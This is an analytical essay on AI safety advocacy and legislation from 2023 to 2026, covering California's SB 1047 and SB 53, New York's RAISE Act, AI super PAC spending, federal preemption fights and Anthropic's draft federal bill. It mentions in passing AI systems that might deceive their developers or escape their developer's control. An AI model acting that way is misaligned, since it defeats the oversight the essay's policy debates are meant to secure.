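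Barnett wanted people to separate the problems others would solve anyway, which might include AI systems that deceive their developers, from those that needed more help. He wrote in the comments that he had always expected governments to regulate a frightening new technology by default, though not always thoughtfully. That expectation fits the community's complaints about the FDA better than the assumption that governments would do nothing.

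If society responds to danger on its own, as Barnett argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, then lobbying was less hopeless than people thought, but also less necessary. His leading example was the executive order, which was only days old and which Trump revoked less than fifteen months later. Barnett was right that governments would notice AI, but he couldn't tell from a few days of good news whether they would keep caring about its dangers.

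### What changed people's minds

Despair over technical work was the earliest cause. Soares wrote in 2020 that MIRI's research push had largely failed, and Yudkowsky's gloomiest posts came out before lc's and well before ChatGPT. Despair explains why people close to MIRI began to want a delay, but many others who signed the 2023 letters were much more hopeful about alignment.

Rapid progress in AI probably persuaded more people. Like the reader who changed sides in the comments on lc's post, they came to see AGI as a problem for the next decade rather than for their children. Winning over researchers one by one, or waiting until strategy was clearer, made less sense with ten years left than with thirty.

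The arguments had changed less. Musk had called for regulation in 2017, and klevanoff had answered the case for waiting that September. Grace found that people moved towards her view when she argued with them in person, and readers later credited her essay with a large shift in strategy. But the essay appeared just as ChatGPT was changing the same people's minds, so nobody can say how much of the shift it caused. Its main effect may have been to make it respectable to say in public what some people already thought.

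Growing public interest in AI best explains why the campaigns started in March 2023 rather than a year earlier. Campaigners needed newspapers to report their open letters and officials to meet their lobbyists. MIRI had been pessimistic since at least 2020 but moved into policy only after outsiders showed they would listen. Without the earlier despair and the shorter forecasts, though, the community might have responded to the new interest by recommending more research.

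### People who remained sceptical

Some people thought the campaigns had succeeded too early, including one researcher who was uneasy because they expected AGI to take more than ten years. Politicians who hear that catastrophe is near may stop listening if several years pass without one.

Others supported slowing down in principle but disliked the proposed pause. If only careful companies obeyed it, careless ones would catch up. Alignment researchers also learn a lot from experiments on advanced models, so a pause might do more good later, when models were closer to being dangerous. And if chips kept improving during a pause, developers might make a sudden leap when it ended. A permanent limit on computing power would avoid some of these objections to a short, voluntary pause.

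In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett wrote that his views made him more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less likely to support heavy regulation.

In the autumn of 2023 the community also came under pressure from campaigners who accused some of their colleagues of hiding their real views. For example, someone might privately want AGI development to stop but think this impossible, and so ask officials for something milder to seem reasonable. The critics called this lying if it predictably misled people, and complained that the community couldn't even agree to say publicly that development should stop.

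A reader who had been hesitant about a draft of Grace's essay later praised the finished version but worried about how people had used it. The arguments winning support for slower AI were often about lost jobs, copyright or disinformation, and the reader thought that anyone who accepted them would have to oppose a great deal of useful technology. The reader thought an alliance with people who held those views was probably still worth making, but that safety advocates would struggle to join one without starting to repeat arguments they didn't believe.

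## What happened when advocates entered politics, 2023 to 2026

After 2023, people from the AI safety community helped write bills, lobbied for them openly and paid for election campaigns. Their record tests two earlier predictions. Some sceptics had expected advocacy to achieve nothing, because legislators wouldn't understand AI or wouldn't restrain a profitable industry. Others, such as Byrnes and Larks, had expected it to backfire by turning AI researchers and companies against safety.

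The prediction that advocacy would backfire is hard to test. Companies usually resist rules that cost them money, so their resistance alone isn't a sign that safety advocates provoked them.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the AI safety community's first serious attempt to pass a law about catastrophic risk. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode and the Economic Security Project co-sponsored the bill, which in California means that they helped draft and promote it.

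The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them.

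OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and so did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Some opponents told startup founders they might go to prison, because the first version required developers to certify their safety plans under penalty of perjury. Wiener removed that provision and dropped a proposed new agency. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the other large companies still objected.

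AI researchers split over the bill. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed it, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Some researchers reacted as Byrnes had feared, but others took the advocates' side against their own employers.

Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest models, whatever people used them for, and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. That is a fair criticism of a size threshold, but a strange reason to leave the largest models without any rules. Newsom had also worried publicly about a chilling effect on the industry. Lobbying probably influenced the veto, but nobody outside his office can say how much.

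Newsom then asked a group of experts, including Li, to recommend something better. Their report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency, outside checks and incident reporting. Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their recommendations, and Encode was again a sponsor. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

SB 53 contains the publication and reporting duties described earlier, but not the audits, the shutdown requirement or the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Newsom signed two more AI bills in 2026, one of which sets up a register of AI auditors. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, neither bill contains the "kill switch" that was in SB 1047.

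This is a modest achievement. The failed bill also seems to have helped SB 53. Newsom would have had no reason to appoint the experts without a bill to veto, and SB 53 looked moderate by comparison. klevanoff had argued in 2017 that publishing an imperfect proposal lets critics improve it. That is roughly what happened in California, although some critics wanted no law at all.

### The RAISE Act and Alex Bores

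New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former software engineer, wrote it with state senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. By then Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan, and part of the AI industry was trying to stop him.

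His opponents had founded Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, in August 2025. Its largest donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* quotes a Washington Post report that the network also aimed "to quash a philosophical debate" about whether AI might overpower humanity. The network named Bores as its first target in November 2025.

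A rival network, Public First, supported stronger safeguards and backed Bores. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit in February 2026. WYSU (2026) reported that the company did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while well-funded groups opposed regulation. Anthropic stipulated that the gift could not be spent on elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a further $1 million to the super PACs, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

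Estimates of spending on the race differ. Sledge found from federal records that the two networks had spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, put the spending at more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* gives a similar figure for spending against him but $19.26 million for spending in his favor, probably because it includes other committees with ties to Anthropic. In both breakdowns, the safety side spent about twice as much as Leading the Future.

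Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, by 35.0% to 39.1%. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent. Bores was also up against a super PAC backed by the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, which spent $10 million promoting Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

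Bores did much better than Carrick Flynn had in 2022. Unlike Flynn, he already held elected office and had gotten a law passed. Leading the Future may also have helped him by making him famous. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

But an analyst quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) thought that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted the attack to send a message to other candidates. Bores had warned before the vote that the spending would deter legislators, according to Newsday (2026). It did not deter all of them, since Illinois passed its own bill on the most capable models that spring. But it may still have deterred some, because we can't count the bills that legislators were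 too nervous to introduce.

### AI money in the midterms

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published the same month, put the amount it had reported raising at just over $75 million. Some of its spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny summarises an Intercept finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules.

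Safety advocates were able to match their opponents' spending in the elections. By late June, groups that wanted more regulation had spent nearly $28 million and groups that wanted less had spent $22 million, according to Transformer figures cited by Fortune (2026). These figures exclude the companies' ordinary lobbying, which continues whether or not there is an election.

The industry's side became more cautious as the public grew angrier about AI. A few days before the November election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called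 her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan, who cited a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Public First, which has an obvious interest in that interpretation, called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, but they would probably have struggled anyway, since Democrats won control of Congress. Earlier in the year, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) cautioned that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

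Votes on AI itself are better evidence. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

### The fight over state laws

Leading the Future's main demand, that federal law should override state AI laws, had failed in Congress once before the network existed. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill. Amodei publicly opposed the ban and proposed a national transparency standard instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

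Safety groups lobbied against the ban, but most of the credit for its defeat belongs to others. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* attributes the defeat to workers' and consumers' advocates, who argued that states would lose protections they were already using. Republican governors, child safety campaigners and country musicians who feared AI imitations of their voices also opposed the ban. Grace had pointed out in 2022 that people outside the AI safety community could also ask for regulation, and in this case they provided most of the votes.

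Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress left the measure out of its annual defence bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

The argument changed in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years but, unlike earlier proposals, would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year in return. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In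 July its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft.

People worried about catastrophe disagreed about whether the trade was worth making. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal plan so far for the most capable models, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it do more harm than good as written. Bullock wanted Congress to fix it rather than abandon it. Muehlhauser's old uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm remained, but advocates could now examine it clause by clause in an actual bill.

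### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws without passing a rigorous federal one, according to The American Bazaar (2026). On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of the federal bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices.

Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess AI companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would have to report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finding it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The risk would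 have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act and found it weaker in several ways:

- Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.
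- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators.
- The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell it to consider the harm of failing to block it.
- States could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, and the Commerce Department could never set safety standards of its own.

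Hashim preferred Anthropic's provisions on security, models that escape control and the automation of AI research. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored both Californian bills, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thought courts would probably find it harder to restrict a dangerous model under the draft than under existing law.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative text and did not include everything it wanted. He said some of the company's newer ideas were not yet ready to become law. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), who quoted the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not reassured, because a bill that a company circulates shows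 legislators what it would settle for.

Anthropic had helped to pass SB 53 and paid for a good deal of advocacy, much as Alexander had hoped friendly companies would. But a company that the law would regulate has reasons to make it hard to enforce, and legislators may assume that anything the "safety" company accepts is safe enough. The advocates, at least, were still independent enough of Anthropic to attack its draft in public, and they won a concession within a weekend.

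### Whether industry would have fought anyone

Safety advocates proposed laws, and AI investors then put together a large fund to oppose them. This looks like the backlash that Larks and Byrnes feared, but the industry might have organised against expensive rules no matter who proposed them.

Cryptocurrency companies' political spending is the best evidence for the rival explanation. Their super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who favoured regulating them and reward those who didn't. Sledge describes it as the model for the AI networks. Crypto groups spent about $170 million in the 2026 elections, more than twice as much as the AI groups on both sides, even though nobody had warned Congress that cryptocurrency might cause human extinction. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (Molly White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which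 its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Other industries have behaved similarly. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on a California ballot measure to avoid treating their drivers as employees. Technology companies also lobbied hard against Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state postponed it. That law was motivated mainly by concern about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, not about extinction.

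Still, the community's advocacy seems to have affected when the AI industry organised and whom it attacked first. SB 1047 was the first state bill to unite so many AI companies and investors in opposition. Leading the Future appeared the following year, reportedly to end the debate about AI overpowering humanity, and first targeted the author of a safety law. If safety advocates had stayed quiet, the same donors might have waited another year or two, or first targeted someone who wanted to restrict data centres.

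The opposition would count as a backfire only if it also left the world with weaker rules than it would have had if advocates had stayed silent. That had not happened by the November elections, when three states had laws on the most capable models and Congress had not overridden them. This could still change, because a weak federal law that cancelled the state laws and was hard to amend might be worse than no federal law.

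### From Bletchley to Paris

The shift in international politics looked more like a backlash. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. For the third meeting, in Paris in February 2025, the organisers replaced the "AI Safety Summit" with an "AI Action Summit". Whittlestone quotes Vice President Vance telling the delegates, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement, although Britain declined partly because the statement did too little about security.

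Whittlestone lists several possible causes, including new governments, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI. All of them are more plausible than a backlash against advocates. France had a promising AI company and wanted investment, and Trump had won an election in which AI safety was hardly an issue. Advocates may have contributed a little by making strong claims in 2023 that visible events had not yet borne out. In early 2025, politicians who had heard that the danger was urgent could see mostly useful chatbots.

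The mood in Washington changed again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock describes a remarkable shift among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. By September members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI, though McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that regulation might not come quickly. Officials were reacting to what an AI system could visibly do, as they had after ChatGPT. Advocates have had more influence over what officials did once they were interested than over whether they became interested.

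### Public opinion

Americans were worried about AI throughout these years, Republicans about as much as Democrats. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, including 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, and 10% were more excited than concerned. That spring, Gallup had asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose to keep the rules, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans.

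The parties differed more over whom to trust. Pew found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, probably in large part because of who was president. By mid-2026 an advocate had counted 39 members of Congress, 21 Democrats and 18 Republicans, who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. The early fear that AI safety would become one party's cause has not come true, although a Democratic Congress facing a Republican president could still make it one.

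Support for a general principle does not reliably predict support for a particular bill. In August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 70% of Californians supported SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28% support after telling people that the bill could cost small startups tens of millions of dollars in fines and drive companies out of the state. An industry with money for advertisements can present the Chamber's description to many voters.

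Leading the Future seems to have known that praising AI would not win votes. Its advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, called him a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). An NBC News poll in the spring of 2026 found that voters had a lower net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

But most of this anger isn't about extinction. Transformer cites a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation in which existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The following month somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and posted in the online chat of PauseAI, a group that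 campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. People who warned against alarming the public had this kind of harm in mind, though one man's alleged crime is weak evidence about a movement.

Advocates disagree about whether to join the wider anger about AI. The commentator Anton Leicht argues in the same article that a popular movement would concentrate on issues like data centres and drop extinction risk, while damaging the experts' credibility. Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing support for the campaign group Humans First, replies that Congress will listen to whichever groups turn up, and that safety advocates will have no power without allies. In the midterms, anger about AI helped to decide elections, as McCoy would expect, but many of the winners had promised action on data centres and few had promised anything about superintelligence, which fits Leicht's argument.

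## What the years of restraint cost and what they saved

By 2025 people in AI safety were arguing over whether they should have entered politics years earlier. Critics of the restraint think it left advocates without allies in Congress, experienced lobbyists or finished bills when politicians became interested in 2023. They also think it wasted the years when AI companies had little reason to fight legislation. Defenders reply that there was little to campaign for then and hardly anyone to do it.

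### Three researchers for every advocate

The critics' main statistic comes from *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a 2025 series of posts by Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small lobbying group called the Center for AI Policy. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on American AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

He classified people mostly by job title, using organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations and communications staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups, and left out civil servants, technical alignment researchers and people who recruit or organise conferences. He did not publish the list of names because many of the organisations prefer a low profile, so anyone who wants to check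 it has to ask him or repeat the work.

The ratio changes a little depending on who is counted. Green-Lowe left out his own ten staff, who expected to lose their jobs because most of the field's big donors had turned the group down. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He also left out the 22 people at the research group Epoch AI, and counting them as researchers would raise it to 4.0. Some researchers also do a bit of advocacy. If each spends a tenth of their time on it and is half as effective as a professional advocate, the ratio is about 2.8.

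Researchers clearly outnumbered advocates. Green-Lowe argued that this was a mistake, comparing researchers to surveyors on a building site. A crew of 1,000 builders can use a full-time surveyor, but a crew of two needs both people putting up walls. In the same way, a paper about AI policy changes nothing unless somebody turns it into a bill and somebody else persuades legislators to vote for it. But the imbalance isn't necessarily a mistake. The comparison is a bit unfair to research, because a survey is useful on only one site, whereas advocates and officials everywhere can use the same good paper.

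The count is also for 2025, two years after the community turned towards advocacy. The imbalance was presumably worse during the years of restraint, which the count doesn't cover.

Green-Lowe's stories about Congress are more persuasive than his ratio. In December 2024 at least five offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't protect people at AI companies. The following April, a congressional district office director asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. Nobody needed more research to answer these questions. (He was also appealing for money at the time, so he had a reason to tell stories in which a few more lobbyists would have helped.)

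### What the critics think was lost

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French AI safety centre CeSIA, made a similar case from Europe in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). He guessed that at least a third of the policymakers he had met at international forums had never had a real conversation about the gravest risks. To his knowledge, CeSIA was the first organisation to present on loss of control over AI at three major international institutions. In 2023, industry had 84 of the European Commission's 97 senior-level meetings on AI, and civil society had 12.

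Segerie's best argument that the lost time mattered is that persuasion is slow. He cited research finding that long doorstep conversations, one of the most effective methods political scientists have tested, shifted people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. A single half-hour meeting with a minister's adviser probably does very little, and officials tend to believe a warning only after hearing it from several people they trust. If that is right, a few months of meetings in 2023 could not make up for the years without them since 2017.

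The shortage of experienced lobbyists is a less convincing cost of restraint, because more money from donors in 2024 could have mostly fixed it. Green-Lowe himself thought that advocacy groups could recruit lobbyists fairly quickly with headhunters and several years of guaranteed funding. His own group took all of 2024 to hire ten people, but he blamed its small and uncertain budget.

The lack of drafted bills is easier to trace to the earlier advice. One LessWrong commenter knew someone who was gaining influence in the American government but left to do research because the AI governance community had nothing for them to ask for. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another commenter blamed cautious funders who didn't understand policy. This commenter thought there had always been enough ideas to start with, and that nobody learns to design good policy without dealing with people in government.

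Critics are only partly right that opposition used to be weak. Google spent about $18 million on federal lobbying in 2017, more than any other company, though hardly any of that can have concerned AGI. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Green-Lowe counted 299 federal lobbyists for Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI in 2024, but he thought most of them would have had jobs anyway, on issues like copyright and privacy, and that any serious AI bill would have met resistance whenever it appeared. Still, a bill in 2017 would have threatened much less revenue. Transformer similarly criticized working behind the scenes for leaving a vacuum for industry lobbyists to fill, though it did not consider the old fear of starting a race paranoid.

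*Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (Kuperman 2026) argued that convincing the public isn't enough to change policy. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, and more have opposed the Cuban embargo than supported it since 1999, yet the federal marijuana ban and the embargo both survived. Kuperman concluded that Congress rarely acts on a popular idea unless its members fear losing their seats, so people who want strict AI laws need an electoral movement.

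These examples support starting early, but they also give reason to doubt how much a movement can achieve. Campaigners have been organising for legal marijuana since about 1970, and federal law still forbids it. Kuperman's post ended with an odd remedy, advertising a campaign to make Dustin Moskovitz president. A reader replied that a small chance of persuading a likely president might be worth more than a tiny chance of electing an ideal one.

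### Why the loss may have been small

Berger and Oehlsen defend Open Philanthropy's early choices by pointing out how little it had to work with. The organisation started in AI safety two years before researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It gave its grantees a lot of freedom and funded people who disagreed about the risks and the remedies, which was reasonable when it didn't know who was right. But that uncertainty doesn't explain the lack of advocates as well, since a funder supporting a range of approaches could have included advocacy.

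In 2023 a LessWrong member asked *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* for the public's sudden interest. Some of the replies gave good reasons. The field had been tiny, and most of the researchers it might have diverted to public outreach were computer scientists with no special talent for it. Any plan would have gone out of date every couple of years, because nobody knew which policies to ask for or which objections to expect. For fifteen years the public had cared far more about issues like health care, and there was no sign that this would change so abruptly.

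Other people's memories fit this account. Somebody familiar with FHI's work recalled that dozens of subjects each deserved their own organisation but got about a fifth of one junior person's time. One of the first people to try AI policy work in Washington, in 2018, said they had done badly at it and warned that socially inept people were a serious problem there. A campaign run in 2017 by whoever was available might have been quite bad.

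Another reply rejected the question's premise and credited the warm reception in 2023 to twenty years of groundwork. Famous scientists signed the statement on extinction partly because they could read and check arguments that already existed. This is a fair point about the value of research, but the groundwork was books, papers and blog posts, and we can't tell from it whether a few lobbyists would have spoiled it.

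The discussion also contained evidence that someone could have prepared. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had expected Google to see AI as a mortal threat to its search engine once language models did well enough on a standard test of knowledge. He thought this would happen in 2023, so during 2022 he did much less technical work and wrote material for outsiders instead. He also held back a finished paper for months so that it would come out around the release of GPT-4. A participant who had worked at an AI company and advised decision-makers privately thought that plan had gone well, but wished the community had prepared some "huge asks" in case opinion moved quickly. Another recalled that the subculture's thinkers had sometimes discouraged people from broad outreach.

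### Leicht's criticism of safety politics

Anton Leicht thinks that much of what safety advocates did after 2023 made their position worse, which suggests that earlier campaigns could have done the same. In *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* (2024), he argued that the policy window had been too small for people's ambitions and that California's SB 1047 had left behind a galvanised opposition.

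*AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025) attributes the successes of 2023 to reaching politicians before they had opinions about AI. Rishi Sunak knew he needed someone to explain AI to him, and the experts who did could include their warnings. By 2025 politicians thought they already understood AI, and an aide could find out in one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

Advocates then needed another source of power, and Leicht considered three. AI safety polled well, but voters didn't rank it among their priorities. Republicans associated it with Biden and Democrats hadn't adopted it as a cause, so it faced partisan opposition without either party's support. And safety measures were too costly to pass quietly with bipartisan support, as cheap technical ones sometimes do.

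Leicht warned against what he called "poisoned wins", such as strong safety language in state bills or alliances with environmentalists against data centres. He expected that opponents would blame the safety movement for every defect in those bills, and that the laws would barely affect how the most advanced AI turned out. He thought advocates should save their political capital for fights that mattered more.

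This is a serious argument for patience, but it also supports the critics. Leicht traced the lack of public support to effective altruists' early decision to be an elite movement with little to offer the general public. If politicians were most open to persuasion before they had formed their own views, advocates who arrived late had less influence. They reached Sunak in time in 2023, but Schmidt's commission had already become Congress's first guide to AI, a role some of them had hoped to fill.

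The quiet approach, which avoided public campaigns, also caused some of the partisan damage that Leicht described. One LessWrong reader blamed Republican hostility on technocrats who took their ideas straight to the Biden administration, arguing that its adoption of those ideas was enough to turn Republicans against them. Green-Lowe replied that the hostility was fairly weak, but he agreed that an executive order can't be bipartisan. He wanted advocates to insist on sponsors from both parties.

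### What Congress could have passed

Congress considered several AI measures before ChatGPT, and what happened to them is a rough guide to what an AGI lobbyist could have achieved.

| Introduced | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | SELF DRIVE Act: national safety rules for driverless cars | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate |
| 2017 | FUTURE of AI Act: a federal advisory committee on AI | Did not pass |
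| 2018 | A commission on AI and national security, later chaired by Schmidt | Became law in a defence bill |
| 2019 | Algorithmic Accountability Act: checks for bias and other harms in automated decisions | Did not pass |
| 2020 | National AI Initiative Act: research coordination and a voluntary framework for managing AI risks | Became law in a defence bill in January 2021 |

Congress was willing to create commissions, fund research and ask for voluntary standards, but not to impose duties on AI developers, even over bias, which was already a familiar problem. A licensing law for AGI had practically no chance in 2017 or 2020, no matter who lobbied for it.

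An AI law written in 2017 would probably have been a bad fit for later systems. The most impressive AI systems of the time played board games, and few people expected danger to come from a program trained to predict text. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that could be responsible for damage they caused. The Commission never took up the idea, but it gives some sense of what politicians would have put into law.

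By 2020 the technology was easier to regulate sensibly. Researchers at OpenAI had shown that language models improve predictably as developers use more computing power, and GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. If Congress had set a reporting threshold at ten times that figure, it would have been lower than the thresholds Europe and California later chose, and it would have covered GPT-4, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates. The law would have applied to the right kind of system, though officials would have had to raise the threshold as training runs grew.

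The most realistic missed opportunity is therefore small. A few good lobbyists in 2020 might have persuaded Congress to add a sentence or two on dangerous capabilities to the National AI Initiative Act, or a duty to collect reports of accidents. The act assigned the writing of the voluntary framework to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where the government set up the American AI safety institute three years later without a specific act of Congress. An earlier mandate in law would have better protected the institute when the administration changed, though a hostile president can still deprive an agency of resources even if it has such a mandate.

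### The test in Brussels

The European Union is a better test of the fear that an early law would lock in bad rules, because the Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released.

The proposal had the kind of flaw that cautious people expected. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, explain that the requirements for a system depended on its intended purpose. Software for sorting job applications, for example, was high-risk. But a growing number of systems had no intended purpose, since a language model can sort job applications, write poems or do thousands of other things. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*, the draft effectively exempted the developers of such general-purpose models from several requirements.

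The Future of Life Institute had never shared the community's reluctance to campaign. In August 2021 it told the European Commission that the draft AI Act did not address general-purpose AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*. That November, Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations between member states, suggested that these systems might need separate treatment. By May 2022 the institute had published *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, which proposed wording for individual articles. Member states agreed on a text that covered general-purpose AI in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, but left the details for later.

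The Future of Life Institute's draft definition of a general-purpose system wasn't very good by today's standards. It covered any system that could perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, pattern detection or answering questions. Read literally, this could include a simple dictation program. But the definition didn't have to be right, because legislators rewrote it. The final law's definition is based instead on how wide a range of tasks a model can do.

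An early draft contained a serious mistake, but legislators mostly corrected it before it could do harm. This weakens the lock-in argument, at least for laws that take three years to pass. It also supports klevanoff's old claim that people learn by putting proposals in front of officials. The institute could help because it was already involved when the gap appeared.

It is harder to say how much difference the institute made. The Tech Policy Press article, which presents the institute's warning as important, comes from the institute itself. Other groups raised the problem in the same consultation. In 2023 another group, led by people from the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru's research institute and Mozilla, demanded that the law cover general-purpose models. Several of those people were critics of talk about extinction. Europe might have fixed the draft without anyone from AI safety. The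 correction also nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with self-regulation.

### Movements that organised early

People can build political capacity without a bill to promote. The programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, which Muehlhauser admired, is an example. Nobody could have drafted it in 1985, because nobody knew that the Soviet Union would collapse. But according to Open Philanthropy (2014), the programme grew largely out of research and pilot projects funded by the MacArthur, Carnegie and Ford foundations. In November 1991 senators abandoned an initial aid package because their colleagues disliked it. Within weeks, after experts had briefed senators, the Senate approved a new version by 86 votes to 8.

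The community did not entirely neglect this model, since CSET and Horizon copy it fairly closely. But the community lacked the other kind of capacity, an organised public that could pressure politicians who weren't already sympathetic.

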